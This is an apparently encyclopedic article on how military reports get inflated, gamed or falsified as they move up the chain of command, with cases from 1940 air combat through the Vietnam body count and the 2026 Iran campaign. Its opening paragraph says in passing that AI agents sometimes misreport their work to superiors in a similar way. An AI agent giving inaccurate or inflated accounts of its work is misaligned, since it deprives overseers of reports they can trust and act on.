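# Falsified and inflated reporting up the military chain of command

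## How reports reach a commander and where they can go false

Military commanders learn about a war mostly from reports sent up the chain of command, the line of superiors and subordinates that runs from a defence minister to the newest private. The people who write these reports are usually describing their own performance. Upward misreporting means giving a superior a less accurate picture than the reporter could have given, through invention, inflation or omission. Historians and investigators have found false reports in the air forces of the Second World War, in the American army in Vietnam, on the payrolls of Iraq and Afghanistan, and in the Russian army in Ukraine, where soldiers' slang for them is "beautiful reports". AI agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks and then report on the work, sometimes misreport in a similar way.

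Commanders can also be misinformed when nobody has tried to deceive them, because reports change a good deal on their way up the chain of command.

### From the patrol to the capital

Suppose an American infantry squad of nine soldiers walks out of a small base in the morning, comes under fire from a tree line, shoots back and walks home. The first report, called a spot report, goes out by radio within minutes. Soldiers learn its contents by the acronym SALUTE: the enemy's size, activity, location, unit, time of sighting and equipment. The U.S. Marine Corps keeps such messages short because, according to its guidance for reconnaissance patrols, coded formats cut the time on the air and so raise the patrol's chance of survival. Army Study Guide, a website for soldiers, tells those who can't identify a piece of equipment to describe it closely enough for a higher headquarters to do so, which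 means somebody who wasn't at the fight may finish interpreting the report.

A patrol leader gives a fuller account on return. The U.S. Army manual *The Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* requires the leader always to report to the commander and describe the patrol's actions, observations and condition. The U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024) still ends its list of post-patrol tasks with a debrief and a written patrol report. The report form in the Army's manual of message formats (U.S. Army, 2007) has lines for the route, the state of the patrol and its losses, the enemy it met and the damage it did to that enemy, with free text at the end. The damage line calls for a battle damage assessment, an estimate of what an attack destroyed, which is hard to make from two hundred metres outside a tree line.

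The company commander, who has perhaps 150 soldiers, hears several of these accounts a day and merges them into one. Much of the detail survives, because the commander knows the sergeants who led the patrols and can ask them questions. More is lost at the battalion, which controls several companies. The best description of these losses comes from *Fixing Intel* (Flynn, Pottinger and Batchelor, 2010), on the war in Afghanistan, where Major General Michael Flynn was the senior intelligence officer of the NATO-led force. *Fixing Intel* found that battalion intelligence officers knew a great deal about their districts but had too few people to write it down. They summarised informants' reports, intercepted signals and violent incidents, but rarely wrote up patrol debriefs, minutes of meetings with farmers and elders, or the observations of Afghan soldiers and aid workers. So a report of the squad's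 firefight goes up the chain, but what a farmer told the squad leader an hour earlier about who has been threatening the village elders probably doesn't.

A brigade controls several battalions and has resources they lack, including scores of analysts, working networks and a claim on drones and other sensors. Its analysts add the wider pattern, for example by charting how the men in the tree line are linked to a bomb-maker two valleys away. Flynn and colleagues write that brigade staffs in Afghanistan also spent their days making slides of violent incidents and condensing summaries from the field. Battalion officers complained that they learned little from these products, and in many cases they had supplied the information themselves.

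The forms call for more compression at each further step. In the situation report template in the Army Study Guide's *Commander's Situation Report*, the operations line is for a brief description of what the "major combatant elements" did and the result. By the time a division reports, nine soldiers and a tree line appear at most as part of a total. In the U.S. Army formats, the operations summary that a commander sends to the next higher commander has one line for ground operations and another for aircraft sorties flown and "kills claimed". The word "claimed" marks the kills as unconfirmed, but it is easily lost when a staff officer copies the number into a table. The operation report also includes the commander's own overall evaluation of whether the unit can accomplish its mission.

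The national headquarters in Kabul was above the regional commands, which were roughly equivalent to divisions. Its analysts, along with hundreds more in the United States, had to answer questions from generals and the president. When the White House ordered a study of pivotal districts, they could barely gather enough information for rudimentary assessments. The most telling case in *Fixing Intel* is Nawa, a farming district of 70,000 people. Insurgents had hemmed in a small British and American force there until 800 Marines landed in July 2009. Five months later, bomb incidents were down 90 percent. The Marine battalion had kept unusually good records. Every night its analysts, who were spread among the companies, reported by radio everything they had learned in the past 24 hours, and an officer typed it into a master report. Yet the success became known through American news outlets. Flynn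 and his colleagues found little about it in the official reports that reached headquarters, and one of them had to fly to Nawa to get the full story.

The news from Nawa was good, so no one had an obvious motive to hide it. Some reports stayed at ground level because there wasn't enough bandwidth to send them, and others sat on separate networks and forgotten drives. A commander can't conclude that a subordinate concealed a fact just because it never arrived.

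Flynn and colleagues wrote that in counterinsurgency the soldier on the ground usually knows most, and they called the climb through the hierarchy "a journey into greater degrees of cluelessness". In a conventional war, they wrote, satellites and spy planes give higher headquarters the better view of the enemy, and information flows mostly down. Sherman Kent, a scholar who had practised intelligence in the Second World War and whom War on the Rocks quotes, thought that a leader's remoteness from the "fogging detail" might allow a more accurate synthesis than the analyst could reach. That seems right when the errors in reports from below fall in both directions, because some of them cancel out. It fails when they all lean the same way, because inflated counts add up to an inflated total. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), which introduces a study by the RAND analyst Ben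 Connable, describes efforts to assess counterinsurgency campaigns as mired in such aggregated numbers.

### Why the superior has to take someone's word

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows more about how the task went. Almost everyone in an army is both. A battalion commander, for example, is the agent of the brigade commander and the principal of the company commanders.

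The imbalance is severe in war because the commander is so often somewhere else. The National Academies' *Improving the Decision Making Abilities of Small Unit Leaders* (2012) lists distance from the battalion and from other small units as one of the four main challenges of small-unit leadership. A commander can check a report by sending a second patrol to the tree line, pulling drone footage or questioning a prisoner. But each check takes soldiers, hours or aircraft, and the enemy may remove the evidence by carrying away the dead before anyone arrives. A commander who supervises thirty patrols a day can check only a few of their reports and has to trust the rest.

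The subordinate knows this, and also knows that the same commander writes the evaluations on which promotion depends. An extra layer of supervision does not necessarily help. A colonel who receives a captain's inflated figure is well placed to doubt it, but also has a reason to accept it, because the colonel's own superior will judge the battalion by the sum of such figures.

### Error, inflation, omission and invention

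Suppose the squad killed one fighter at the tree line. If two soldiers at opposite ends of the squad each saw him fall, and the squad leader counts him twice and reports two dead, that is an honest error. A leader who knows of one body and reports five has inflated the count. A leader who correctly reports one dead fighter but leaves out a farmer killed by a stray bullet has misled the company by omission. Inventing an event is rarer and bolder, as when a squad sits behind a wall for four hours, never goes near the tree line, and radios in a firefight.

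Article 107 of American military law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, makes it an offence for service members to sign a false record or make any other false official statement if they know it is false and intend to deceive. A court-martial decides the punishment. The core of the wording dates from the military code of 1950.

Honest error rightly falls outside the article. Omission is harder to classify, because a report can be true in every line and still leave out the one fact that mattered. The requirement that the signer know a statement is false also becomes harder to meet as figures move up the chain. A staff major who adds up twelve companies' numbers, privately doubts three of them and signs the total may not *know* that anything in it is false. A brigade's figure can therefore be badly wrong even though nobody above the rank of sergeant has clearly broken the law.

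### Lying upward and lying outward

Armies also use authorized deception, and the standard operation order in the U.S. Army formats has an appendix for it. This deception targets the enemy, and the commander who approves the plan knows the truth, whereas upward misreporting misleads the commander.

Statements to the public complicate this, because the same figure often goes both up the chain of command and out to the press. A press officer may in good faith read out a count that was inflated in reports from below. Headquarters may instead receive an accurate count and publish a more favorable one, which misleads the public even though the internal reporting was accurate. Cases are harder to classify when a headquarters lets its subordinates know that it wants good numbers for the newspapers and then receives them. Whether anyone deceived the headquarters then depends on what its officers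 believed, which documents seldom establish.

### When a true report still misleads

A report can also mislead when every figure in it is correct. This can happen because the outcome (what the superior wants), the measure (the quantity used to represent it) and the report (the figure sent up the chain) are different things.

Suppose a brigade wants a road to be safe for supply convoys. It can't watch the road all day, so it counts patrols. In March a company runs 10 patrols along the whole road, and 12 of 20 convoys get through without an attack. The brigade asks for more patrols. In April it receives a report of 20 patrols, and any of three things may have happened.

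| | Convoys through safely (outcome) | Patrols run (measure) | Patrols reported (report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 12 of 20 | 10 | 10 |
| April, real improvement | 18 of 20 | 20 | 20 |
| April, gaming | 12 of 20 | 20 | 20 |
| April, falsifying | 12 of 20 | 10 | 20 |

In the gaming case, the company sends out 20 patrols, and each walks only to the first bend and turns back. The patrol count has doubled but the road is as dangerous as before, so the measure no longer reflects the outcome. In the falsifying case, the company runs the same patrols as it did in March and doubles the number on the form, so the report no longer matches the measure.

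The three Aprils look identical to the brigade. An inspector who compares the report with the patrol logs will detect the falsification but not the gaming, because when the company games the count, the 20 patrols do take place. If the brigade instead tracked the percentage of convoys that arrived safely, the company might hold trucks back on dangerous days. The percentage would then rise while less food reached the end of the road.

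### Campbell's law

The best-known statement of why this happens comes from outside the military, in the work of Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who studied how governments could tell whether their programmes worked. Campbell (1976) wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these "pessimistic laws", claimed that they held for "at least" the United States, and described the evidence as "predominantly anecdotal".

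The anecdotes include both gaming and falsifying. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could improve it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving them. They also rewarded burglars with lighter sentences for confessing to extra burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed many of those confessions were false. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test, until an outside evaluator found out. Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their target was set in tons and the smallest when it was set in items.

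Campbell contrasts these with the census, which stayed fairly free of corruption. People in Chicago distrusted the vote count despite its many precautions, but trusted the census, which had few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. If that is the reason, a commander can make a reliable number unreliable by starting to grade people on it.

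Campbell's last example comes from the Vietnam War. Early in the war, American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and unbelievably large. In the spirit of Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who brought quantitative management to the Pentagon, the military adopted what looked like a stricter method, the body count, which included only bodies the enemy left on the battlefield. It was meant to be conservative, even if that meant counting too few. But senior officers then began to judge particular battalions by their body counts. Having bodies to count became a goal in itself, alongside or in place of older goals such as control of territory, and pressure to score well passed down to field commanders. Because a guerrilla fighter might be of either sex and almost any age, it was easy to be permissive about which bodies to include.

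Campbell then turns to My Lai, the village where American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians in March 1968. According to Campbell, Lieutenant William Calley, who took part, was "merely engaged in getting bodies to count for the weekly effectiveness report". The passage is persuasive about how a cautious reform turned into an incentive to kill, but much weaker as an explanation of Calley's actions. Campbell offers no testimony about the lieutenant's motives, and a reward for bodies doesn't by itself account for a massacre.

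## Why claims of enemy losses run high: air combat and bombing from 1940 to today

Air forces overclaimed, meaning they reported more enemy losses than the evidence supported, long before American officers in Vietnam judged battalions by body count. Most of the airmen who overclaimed seem to have believed their reports.

Between 10 July and 31 October 1940, the official dates of the Battle of Britain, the Royal Air Force (RAF) estimated that it had destroyed 2,692 German aircraft. The German air force's own records list 1,733 aircraft lost and 643 damaged, according to Devitt (2020) in *Citizen Airman 2*. Even if every damaged aircraft is counted as destroyed, the estimate was more than 300 too high. On 15 September, the day Britain still commemorates, the RAF counted 183 victories, but the true figure was 56. Pen and Sword Books' *WWII* puts the claims for that day at a slightly different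 total, with 176 for the fighters and at least nine for anti-aircraft guns. Philip Noel-Baker, the minister who confirmed in 1947 that the wartime claims had been too high, told Parliament that the pilots had made them in good faith.

### Nine victories from one bomber

The first German raid on London that day consisted of 25 Dornier bombers and 120 escorting fighters. More than 250 British fighters met it. The British pilots, who had been outnumbered for most of the summer, now got in one another's way. When a Dornier came down in central London, nine pilots from five squadrons claimed it. The squadrons' intelligence officers accepted all nine claims, and the group headquarters at Uxbridge recorded nine victories.

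The last pilot to attack that Dornier, Sergeant Ray Holmes, had run out of ammunition, so he cut off its tail with the wing of his Hurricane. He didn't know that pilots of another squadron had already hit it, two of the crew were dead and the rest had jumped. It is hard to say who shot the bomber down, and several men had good reason to think they had.

Excess claims add up quickly. Suppose fighters attack 18 bombers. Twelve crash, and the other six trail smoke, dive into cloud and get home. Every pilot who fires at a bomber and sees it go down claims it.

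| | Bombers | Pilots firing at each | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Crashed | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Crashed | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Flew home smoking | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 18 attacked, 12 lost | | 32 |

The pilots have made 32 claims for 12 bombers without anyone lying. Six of the 20 surplus claims come from mistaking a smoking bomber for a destroyed one. The other 14 appear only when somebody adds up reports that are each reasonable on their own.

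If twice as many fighters went up the next day and twice as many pilots fired at each bomber, but the same number of bombers crashed, the claims would double to 64. Headquarters would think it had won its greatest victory, although it had shot down no more bombers than the day before. Something like this probably happened on 15 September. Over the whole battle the RAF claimed about one and a half aircraft for each one the Germans lost, but that day, with unusually large forces in the air, it claimed more than three.

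American bomber crews over Germany had an even harder time telling who had hit what. The average bomber had ten machine guns and six gunnery positions, so gunners at 360 positions in a formation of 60 might shoot at the same German fighter. According to the U.S. Air Force's *World War II Aerial Victory Credits*, witnesses couldn't determine which bomber had destroyed a fighter, let alone which gunner, and the Army Air Forces quickly stopped systematically crediting gunners. After the raid on Schweinfurt and Regensburg in August 1943, American officers still justified their heavy losses partly by the number of German fighters they believed they had shot down.

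### Why nobody takes the duplicates out

At Uxbridge, a squadron leader and a flight lieutenant collated the claims that had arrived by 7 p.m., in time for vetting and for the BBC's nine o'clock news. The RAF had neither the time nor the staff to investigate them, and no one there had much to gain by trying. An officer who rejects a claim offends a pilot who risked his life for it and gives headquarters a smaller number to announce. Accepting it carries almost no risk for the officer, since the wreck may be at the bottom of the Channel.

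A staff that has to predict how much of the enemy is left has a reason to correct inflated claims, because if it overcounts the enemy's losses, it will underestimate the force still facing it. According to a German army intelligence document reproduced by Panzerworld, from December 1942 the staff cut its own troops' claims of Soviet tank losses by 20 percent for counting errors and double counting, and by 15 percent for tanks that the Soviets could repair. From July 1943 it cut the claims by half, and it wasn't sure that was enough.

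The German air force had the same reason to be careful in 1940 but wasn't. Its pilots overclaimed badly, its intelligence officers underestimated the British fighter force, and its crews heard that the RAF was down to its last 50 fighters. On 15 September they met five times that number over London. Devitt writes that the sight damaged their morale.

A standard discount is also imprecise, because the rate of overclaiming changes from one battle to the next. In the example above, halving the first day's 32 claims gives 16, close to the true 12, but halving the second day's 64 gives 32.

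### Bombing in the dark

Night bomber crews often did not know where they were. In 1941 the RAF was attacking Germany mainly at night, and its crews gave encouraging reports at debriefing. Then a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, examined photographs from the raids of June and July. The Butt Report, quoted in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, concluded that of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, "only one in three got within five miles". A circle five miles in radius covers nearly 80 square miles, so even that third includes crews who hit nothing of value.

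The proportion was two in three over the French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. These figures count only aircraft that reported an attack, so the share of all bombers sent out was lower.

The moon's effect on bombing accuracy is a reason to think that most of the crews were honest. Crews had the same motives to exaggerate on any night of the month, but on the darkest nights 14 out of 15 crews who reported an attack were more than five miles from the target, as one would expect if they were lost and didn't know it.

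### Tanks at Mortain

Pilots made similar mistakes in daylight. On 7 August 1944, German armoured divisions attacked near Mortain in Normandy to try to reach the sea and cut off the American forces that had broken out to the south. When the mist cleared around noon, RAF Typhoons armed with rockets found the tanks bunched on narrow roads and attacked them until evening. Price reports in *The rocket-firing Typhoons in Normandy* that the pilots claimed 84 tanks destroyed, 35 probably destroyed and 21 damaged.

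Allied investigators later searched the ground and found 43 German tanks. They attributed nine of the losses to aircraft (seven to rockets and two to bombs) and 19 to anti-tank weapons on the ground. Crews had abandoned or blown up another 11, and the cause of the last four was unclear.

The Typhoon's rockets were poor at hitting tanks. An earlier wartime report had put the chance that a full salvo of eight would hit a tank in combat at about 0.7 percent. At that rate, the 2,088 rockets the Typhoons fired on all fronts that day would have hit about two tanks. The pilots couldn't see how often they missed. They had to pull out of the dive as soon as they fired, so no camera recorded the strike, and smoke and dust soon covered the roads. Several pilots might attack the same tank, and almost any armoured vehicle looked like a tank from the air.

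No. 2 Operational Research Section, the British army's team of scientists, published its survey in *Operational Research in Northwest Europe* (1946), which describes a long argument with the RAF over the findings. The team still concluded that the rockets had caused great confusion and hastened the collapse of the German attack. Prisoners said that tank crews were terrified of rockets, and some crews climbed out and ran. The pilots had greatly overestimated the number of tanks they destroyed, but they were largely right that they had helped to stop the attack.

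German officers' reports up the chain of command blamed aircraft for most of their tank losses, although the searchers found that ground weapons had caused twice as many. Price attributes this partly to smoke and confusion and partly to the officers' wish to blame the German air force for failing to protect them rather than admit that American ground troops had beaten them.

*Typhoons in the Battle of Mortain, August 1944* (2019), a post on a blog about RAF history, argues that the army's survey missed wrecks. British and American airmen had together claimed 252 armoured vehicles destroyed or damaged, and the army team found 78. The team began work on 12 August, after four more days of ground fighting, and most of its finds came from a small area. Engineers were already clearing one road while the RAF's own researchers counted the vehicles on it. The researchers later heard of three German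 salvage depots nearby, but almost everything had gone by the time they arrived. A few weeks afterwards, the army team overlooked some 2,265 vehicles around Falaise.

These are good reasons to treat 43 tanks as a minimum, but they do little to support the pilots' figure. A direct hit by a rocket usually left nothing worth towing away, and investigators who flew over the battlefield saw no vehicles beyond those they had found on the ground. Rockets also destroyed few of the armoured vehicles that the Germans left behind in their retreat at Falaise. The team there worked out what had happened to 385 of them, and rockets had destroyed 14.

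### The carriers that did not sink

At Formosa, now Taiwan, overclaiming affected the course of a campaign. American carriers began raiding the island on 12 October 1944 to keep Japanese aircraft there from interfering with the coming landing on Leyte, in the Philippines. Japan had been saving its aircraft for that invasion while it hurried new pilots through training. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-038-2*, the head of the Japanese fleet was out of communication when the raids began, and his chief of staff, Vice Admiral Ryunosuke Kusaka, sent the aircraft into battle too early. In a 1952 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Japanese air commander at Formosa put his combined army and navy force at 720 planes and admitted that its fighting ability had seriously declined.

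The returning crews described a massacre of the American fleet. On 17 October, the newspaper report *HALSEY'S FLEET* carried the Japanese news agency's claim that nine American carriers had been sunk or damaged. A day later, according to *GREAT AMERICAN AIR VICTORIES*, Japanese broadcasts claimed between 40 and 52 warships sunk or damaged. People celebrated in the streets, and the radio compared the battle to Japan's defeat of the Russian fleet in 1905. According to Weapons and Warfare, Japanese headquarters claimed 45 ships sunk, including 11 carriers and four battleships.

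The Americans had lost no ships. Business Insider puts the actual damage at 89 planes and two cruisers, which the navy towed away for repair. Japan lost about 500 aircraft.

The Japanese claims probably began as honest mistakes. Many crews were barely trained, they often attacked at dusk or in the dark, and a Japanese plane burning on the water could look like a burning ship. Weapons and Warfare treats the figures as an attempt to raise morale and hide a defeat, which may be true of the broadcasts.

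Within days, the navy's search planes were sighting American carriers that had supposedly been sunk. The naval staff reviewed the claims and concluded that its airmen had sunk few carriers, if any. Historians of the campaign usually say that the navy didn't tell the army this, which is harder to excuse than the original claims.

The army had planned to fight its decisive battle on Luzon, the largest island of the Philippines, and only delay the Americans elsewhere. But now it thought the American carriers were crippled. When the Americans landed on Leyte on 20 October, the high command in Tokyo moved the decisive battle there, over the objections of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded in the Philippines. The army shipped tens of thousands of reinforcements to Leyte through waters that American aircraft could still reach, and most of them died.

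The false victory contributed to that decision by making the gamble look much safer than it was, though Tokyo also feared what the Americans would do with airfields on Leyte. The airmen's claims were largely errors, but the navy stayed silent while the army still had time to change its mind.

The real losses at Formosa also left the navy with too few aircraft to cover its ships at the Battle of Leyte Gulf later that month, where it lost four carriers, three battleships and 10 cruisers.

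### Kosovo: 120 tanks, or 93, or 14

Better sensors haven't ended these disputes. In the 1991 Gulf War, CIA analysts studied satellite images and found far less damage to Iraqi tanks than the military believed it had done. According to Just Security, the ground campaign settled the dispute by showing that many of the tanks still worked.

The dispute over how much Serbian equipment NATO destroyed in its 1999 air campaign in Kosovo lasted longer because no ground battle followed. After the war General Henry Shelton, the most senior American officer, announced that NATO had destroyed "around 120 tanks", about 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery pieces and mortars, as quoted in Democracy Now!'s *Serbian Historian Responds to Pentagon Report On NATO Bombing*. In May 2000 *Newsweek* published much lower numbers from what it called a suppressed air force report: 14 tanks, 18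 carriers and 20 artillery pieces, according to the Irish Times. Investigators had gathered these numbers by searching Kosovo for weeks on foot and by helicopter. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, adds that they found evidence of 58 accurate strikes, compared with the 744 that NATO had "confirmed".

By then NATO had published its own count of 93 tanks hit, 26 of them completely destroyed. Pilots had claimed 181 hits on tanks. The Independent reported that nine of these were hits on decoys and that NATO could not confirm another 60. General John Corley, who led the assessment, argued that any army removes its damaged equipment after a fight, so a missing wreck doesn't prove that a shot missed. The Independent noted that this was hard to reconcile with NATO's wartime statements that the Serbian forces were "pinned down".

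The air force also denied that it had hidden anything. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* says that *Newsweek* had obtained a working draft of the part of the study based on equipment still lying in Kosovo. In the same magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, Corley says he knew of no suppressed report. According to a letter to the magazine, the larger count was itself too generous, because late in the process staff had reclassified 16 strikes, first logged as repeated hits, as separate kills. Of the 956 weapons that NATO dropped or fired at tanks, 916 were unguided bombs.

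Some of the disagreement is over the meaning of "killed". A tank that has lost a track has been hit, but it may be driving again within a week. If "killed" means destroyed, Shelton's 120 was far too high even by NATO's own count. *Newsweek*'s 14 is best read as a minimum, because some wrecks were already gone. NATO published its lower figure within months of the war, which supports Just Security's view that the early numbers were premature rather than fraudulent.

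### Iran, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and President Donald Trump said they had been "completely and fully obliterated". The next day the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, issued an early assessment that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by only a few months. Fortune (2025) reported the assessment, citing two people familiar with the document.

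Here the more cautious account went up the chain of command, while the more confident one went to the public. The two accounts were also about different things, since a country can lose a building and still rebuild its programme quickly. An assessment made a day after an attack on underground halls could easily have overstated or understated the damage.

The same argument arose on a larger scale in 2026, during the 40-day air campaign by the United States and Israel against Iran. In March the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Iran's missile and drone programmes were being "overwhelmingly destroyed". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that, according to American intelligence, more than half of Iran's missile launchers were intact. Hegseth also pointed to a fall in launches, but this is weak evidence because a country saving its missiles also launches fewer.

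Israeli officials thought only 20 to 25 percent of the launchers were still usable. KQ2 explains much of the gap: Israel didn't count launchers that were buried or trapped in tunnels as survivors, and the Americans did. A buried launcher can't fire, but it may be able to once somebody digs it out. CNN was the first to report the American assessment, and a Pentagon spokesman called its reporting "completely wrong".

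On 8 April, U.S. Central Command, which ran the American campaign, estimated that it had destroyed more than 85 percent of Iran's defence industry sites and eliminated most of its ballistic missiles and launchers. Chomsky's *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses* reports that unnamed officials gave lower figures. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Intelligence Suggests Iran Still Has Significant Military Power* quotes a similar warning from Lieutenant General James Adams, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who told Congress in written testimony that Iran "retains thousands of missiles and one-way attack UAVs" (drones). The Pentagon's spokesman answered that American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, but a count of attacks is weak evidence of how much Iran had left.

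By May, estimates of what had survived were higher. The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* summarises assessments that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and had regained the use of 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the new intelligence suggested that Trump and his military advisers had overestimated the damage American forces could do to the sites and underestimated how well Iran would recover. The Pentagon called the press coverage "disgraceful".

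Some of the April claims may have been accurate when officers made them, since a site with a blocked entrance is out of action until somebody clears it. It is unclear from the public record whether anyone misinformed the president, who had access to intelligence that was less optimistic than his statements.

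## The Vietnam body count: what happens when careers depend on a number

In Vietnam, an American officer who reported too few enemy dead could lose his chance of promotion, and his superiors also wanted a high count. By contrast, the nine British pilots who claimed the same Dornier in 1940 made honest mistakes, and their careers didn't depend on the claim.

American ground troops fought in South Vietnam from 1965 against the Viet Cong, who were southern communist guerrillas, and the regular North Vietnamese army. In *No Sure Victory*, Daddis (2009) compares the war with Normandy in 1944, where commanders could judge their progress by the ground they took. Vietnam had no front line, and taking a village meant little if the guerrillas came back when the Americans left. Washington also never allowed a large invasion of North Vietnam or of Laos, which the North's troops travelled through to reach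 the South. The American military therefore placed much of its hope in attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers until too few were left to fight (Moïse, *The War in Numbers*, 2024).

### The crossover point

In February 1966, Robert McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, set goals for General William Westmoreland, who led the American headquarters in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV). They wanted more of the population to live in secure areas. They also wanted Westmoreland to wear down enemy forces "at a rate as high as their capability to put men into the field". American officials called the moment when losses overtook replacements the crossover point. The condition is:

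L > R

L is the number of soldiers the enemy loses permanently in a year, through death, crippling wounds, capture or desertion. R is the number who join that year, including southern recruits and troops who come from the North. An army that starts the year with S soldiers ends it with S + R − L, so it shrinks when L is larger than R.

MACV had to estimate all three. It built L mainly from the body count. For every 100 bodies, it added 28 men who it assumed had died of wounds or would never fight again. By 1967 it was adding 35, so each false body in the count added 1.35 false losses to L.

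*A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects the Pentagon's analyses of the war. One from January 1968 gives the official figures for both sides of the inequality.

| | Losses (L) | Replacements (R) | R − L | Change in official enemy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 56,100 | 119,300 | +63,200 | +53,800 |
| 1966 | 90,700 | 172,500 | +81,800 | +59,100 |
| 1967 | 142,600 | 122,000 | −20,600 | −59,300 |

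By these figures, the United States passed the crossover point in 1967. At the end of January 1968, the communists attacked all over South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive and kept up very heavy fighting until late June.

Part of the error was in R. Data for the second half of 1967 were incomplete, so the analysts doubled the first half's figure for troops arriving from the North, although the North was by then sending a surge of men for Tet. The last two columns should also match, but for 1967 they differ by almost 39,000 soldiers.

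### From the battlefield to Saigon

After a firefight, soldiers searched the ground if it was safe, and their commander radioed in the number of bodies. The Viet Cong tried hard to carry away their dead, and jungle and swamp hid other bodies. A November 1967 Pentagon analysis in Thayer's collection lists these problems and adds that officers felt strong pressure to exaggerate when the count made a battle look like a failure.

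Suppose a company kills ten guerrillas, and their comrades carry off six of the bodies. One platoon finds the other four. A second platoon counts two of those four again, along with two dead farmers. A helicopter crew reports four kills in a tree line that nobody searches. The battalion adds up these reports and sends in a count of 12. Staff in Saigon add an allowance for wounds and record 16 enemy soldiers lost.

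Sometimes nobody counted. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led a battalion in Vietnam and later commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled that people would radio him after a battle to ask for the body count. When he said he didn't know, they told him to make up a number, and eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them.

Counting was even harder after an air strike, because ground troops could seldom inspect the target. Helicopter crews flew low enough to see people fall but could not always tell who they were. In Nick Turse's investigation for Type Investigations (2008), Major William Taylor recalls flying over rice paddies with a senior officer, Colonel Ira Hunt, when the door gunner opened fire. Hunt reported two dead Viet Cong by radio. When Taylor asked how he knew, Hunt replied that they were wearing black pajamas, which Taylor had thought were what farm workers wore.

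Artillery crews fired from miles away at targets they couldn't see, and relied on an observer with the infantry. Rules restricted fire near villages. A sergeant who wrote anonymously to the Army's leaders said his battalion commander evaded the rules by declaring that the company was in contact with the enemy when it wasn't. The false report made the shelling permissible and gave the staff a reason to record anyone the shells killed as an enemy soldier.

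Staff could change how the dead were classified as well as the count. On 1 September 1969, American machine gunners and artillery fired on a group of Vietnamese in Quang Tin province. A patrol that went to look found dead and wounded children. Guernica (2013), in an excerpt from Turse's book on the war, reports that one official document listed the dead as Viet Cong and another as North Vietnamese soldiers.

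### Rewards and penalties

An officer usually got only one chance to command troops in Vietnam, for six months to a year. Building a village's trust in its government takes longer than that. Askonas (2017) points out in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that the body count was the one measure a commander could reliably raise before he went home.

Some senior officers set body count quotas. Guernica describes soldiers who earned medals, extra beer, light duty or three days at the beach for confirmed kills. Units with low counts got fewer helicopter rides and had to walk through dangerous country instead. An officer of the 9th Infantry Division said he kept his patrol out because he knew he would be in trouble if he came back without a body or a prisoner.

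In 1970 the Army's acting general counsel commissioned an internal review of the body count. The reviewer wrote that with careers, leave and decorations tied to the count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, "would seem to be practically irresistible".

Shooting a farmer and reporting him as a guerrilla is harder to detect than inventing a body, because an inspector will find a body at the reported location.

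### What the generals said afterwards

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, promising them anonymity. Jones (2026) gives the response rate as 64 percent. The bookseller World of Books gives 67 percent in its listing for *The War Managers*, but it also misdates the survey to 1947.

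Of those who replied, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent thought the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American, was a misleading way to estimate progress. One general called the immensity of the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". (Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy* words the 61 percent answer as "grossly exaggerated", which is a stronger claim.)

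The 61 percent comes to about 70 men, and the generals who didn't reply may have thought differently. The survey also doesn't show how large the inflation was. But the respondents had received the counts and passed them on, and few had anything to gain by calling their own reports false. Their anonymity mattered, too. After the book came out in 1977, Westmoreland telephoned Kinnard several times to find out which general had made a particular comment, and Kinnard refused to tell him.

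### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a rice-growing region with nearly six million people. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead and lost 267 of its own soldiers. It captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 people it said it had killed.

Counts of captured weapons are a useful check because they are harder to invent. A unit that reports a rifle has to hand it in. Moïse writes that in the early 1960s these counts were much more reliable than figures on enemy losses.

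According to Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, Army officials explained the gap by saying that weapons were hard to recover because the ground was swampy and many of the engagements took place at night or involved aircraft. MACV added that many guerrillas carried no weapon. The explanation has some merit, since a helicopter crew can't easily pick up a rifle from a paddy in the dark.

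It doesn't explain enough, though. The anonymous sergeant, who had served in the division, wrote that his unit would report weapons as destroyed or dropped in a canal, even in the dry season, when many canals had no water. Major Edwin Deagle, who analysed the division's statistics, found that one of its ten infantry battalions had captured 40 percent of the weapons. If swamps were the main problem, it is hard to see why the other nine battalions in the same delta did so much worse.

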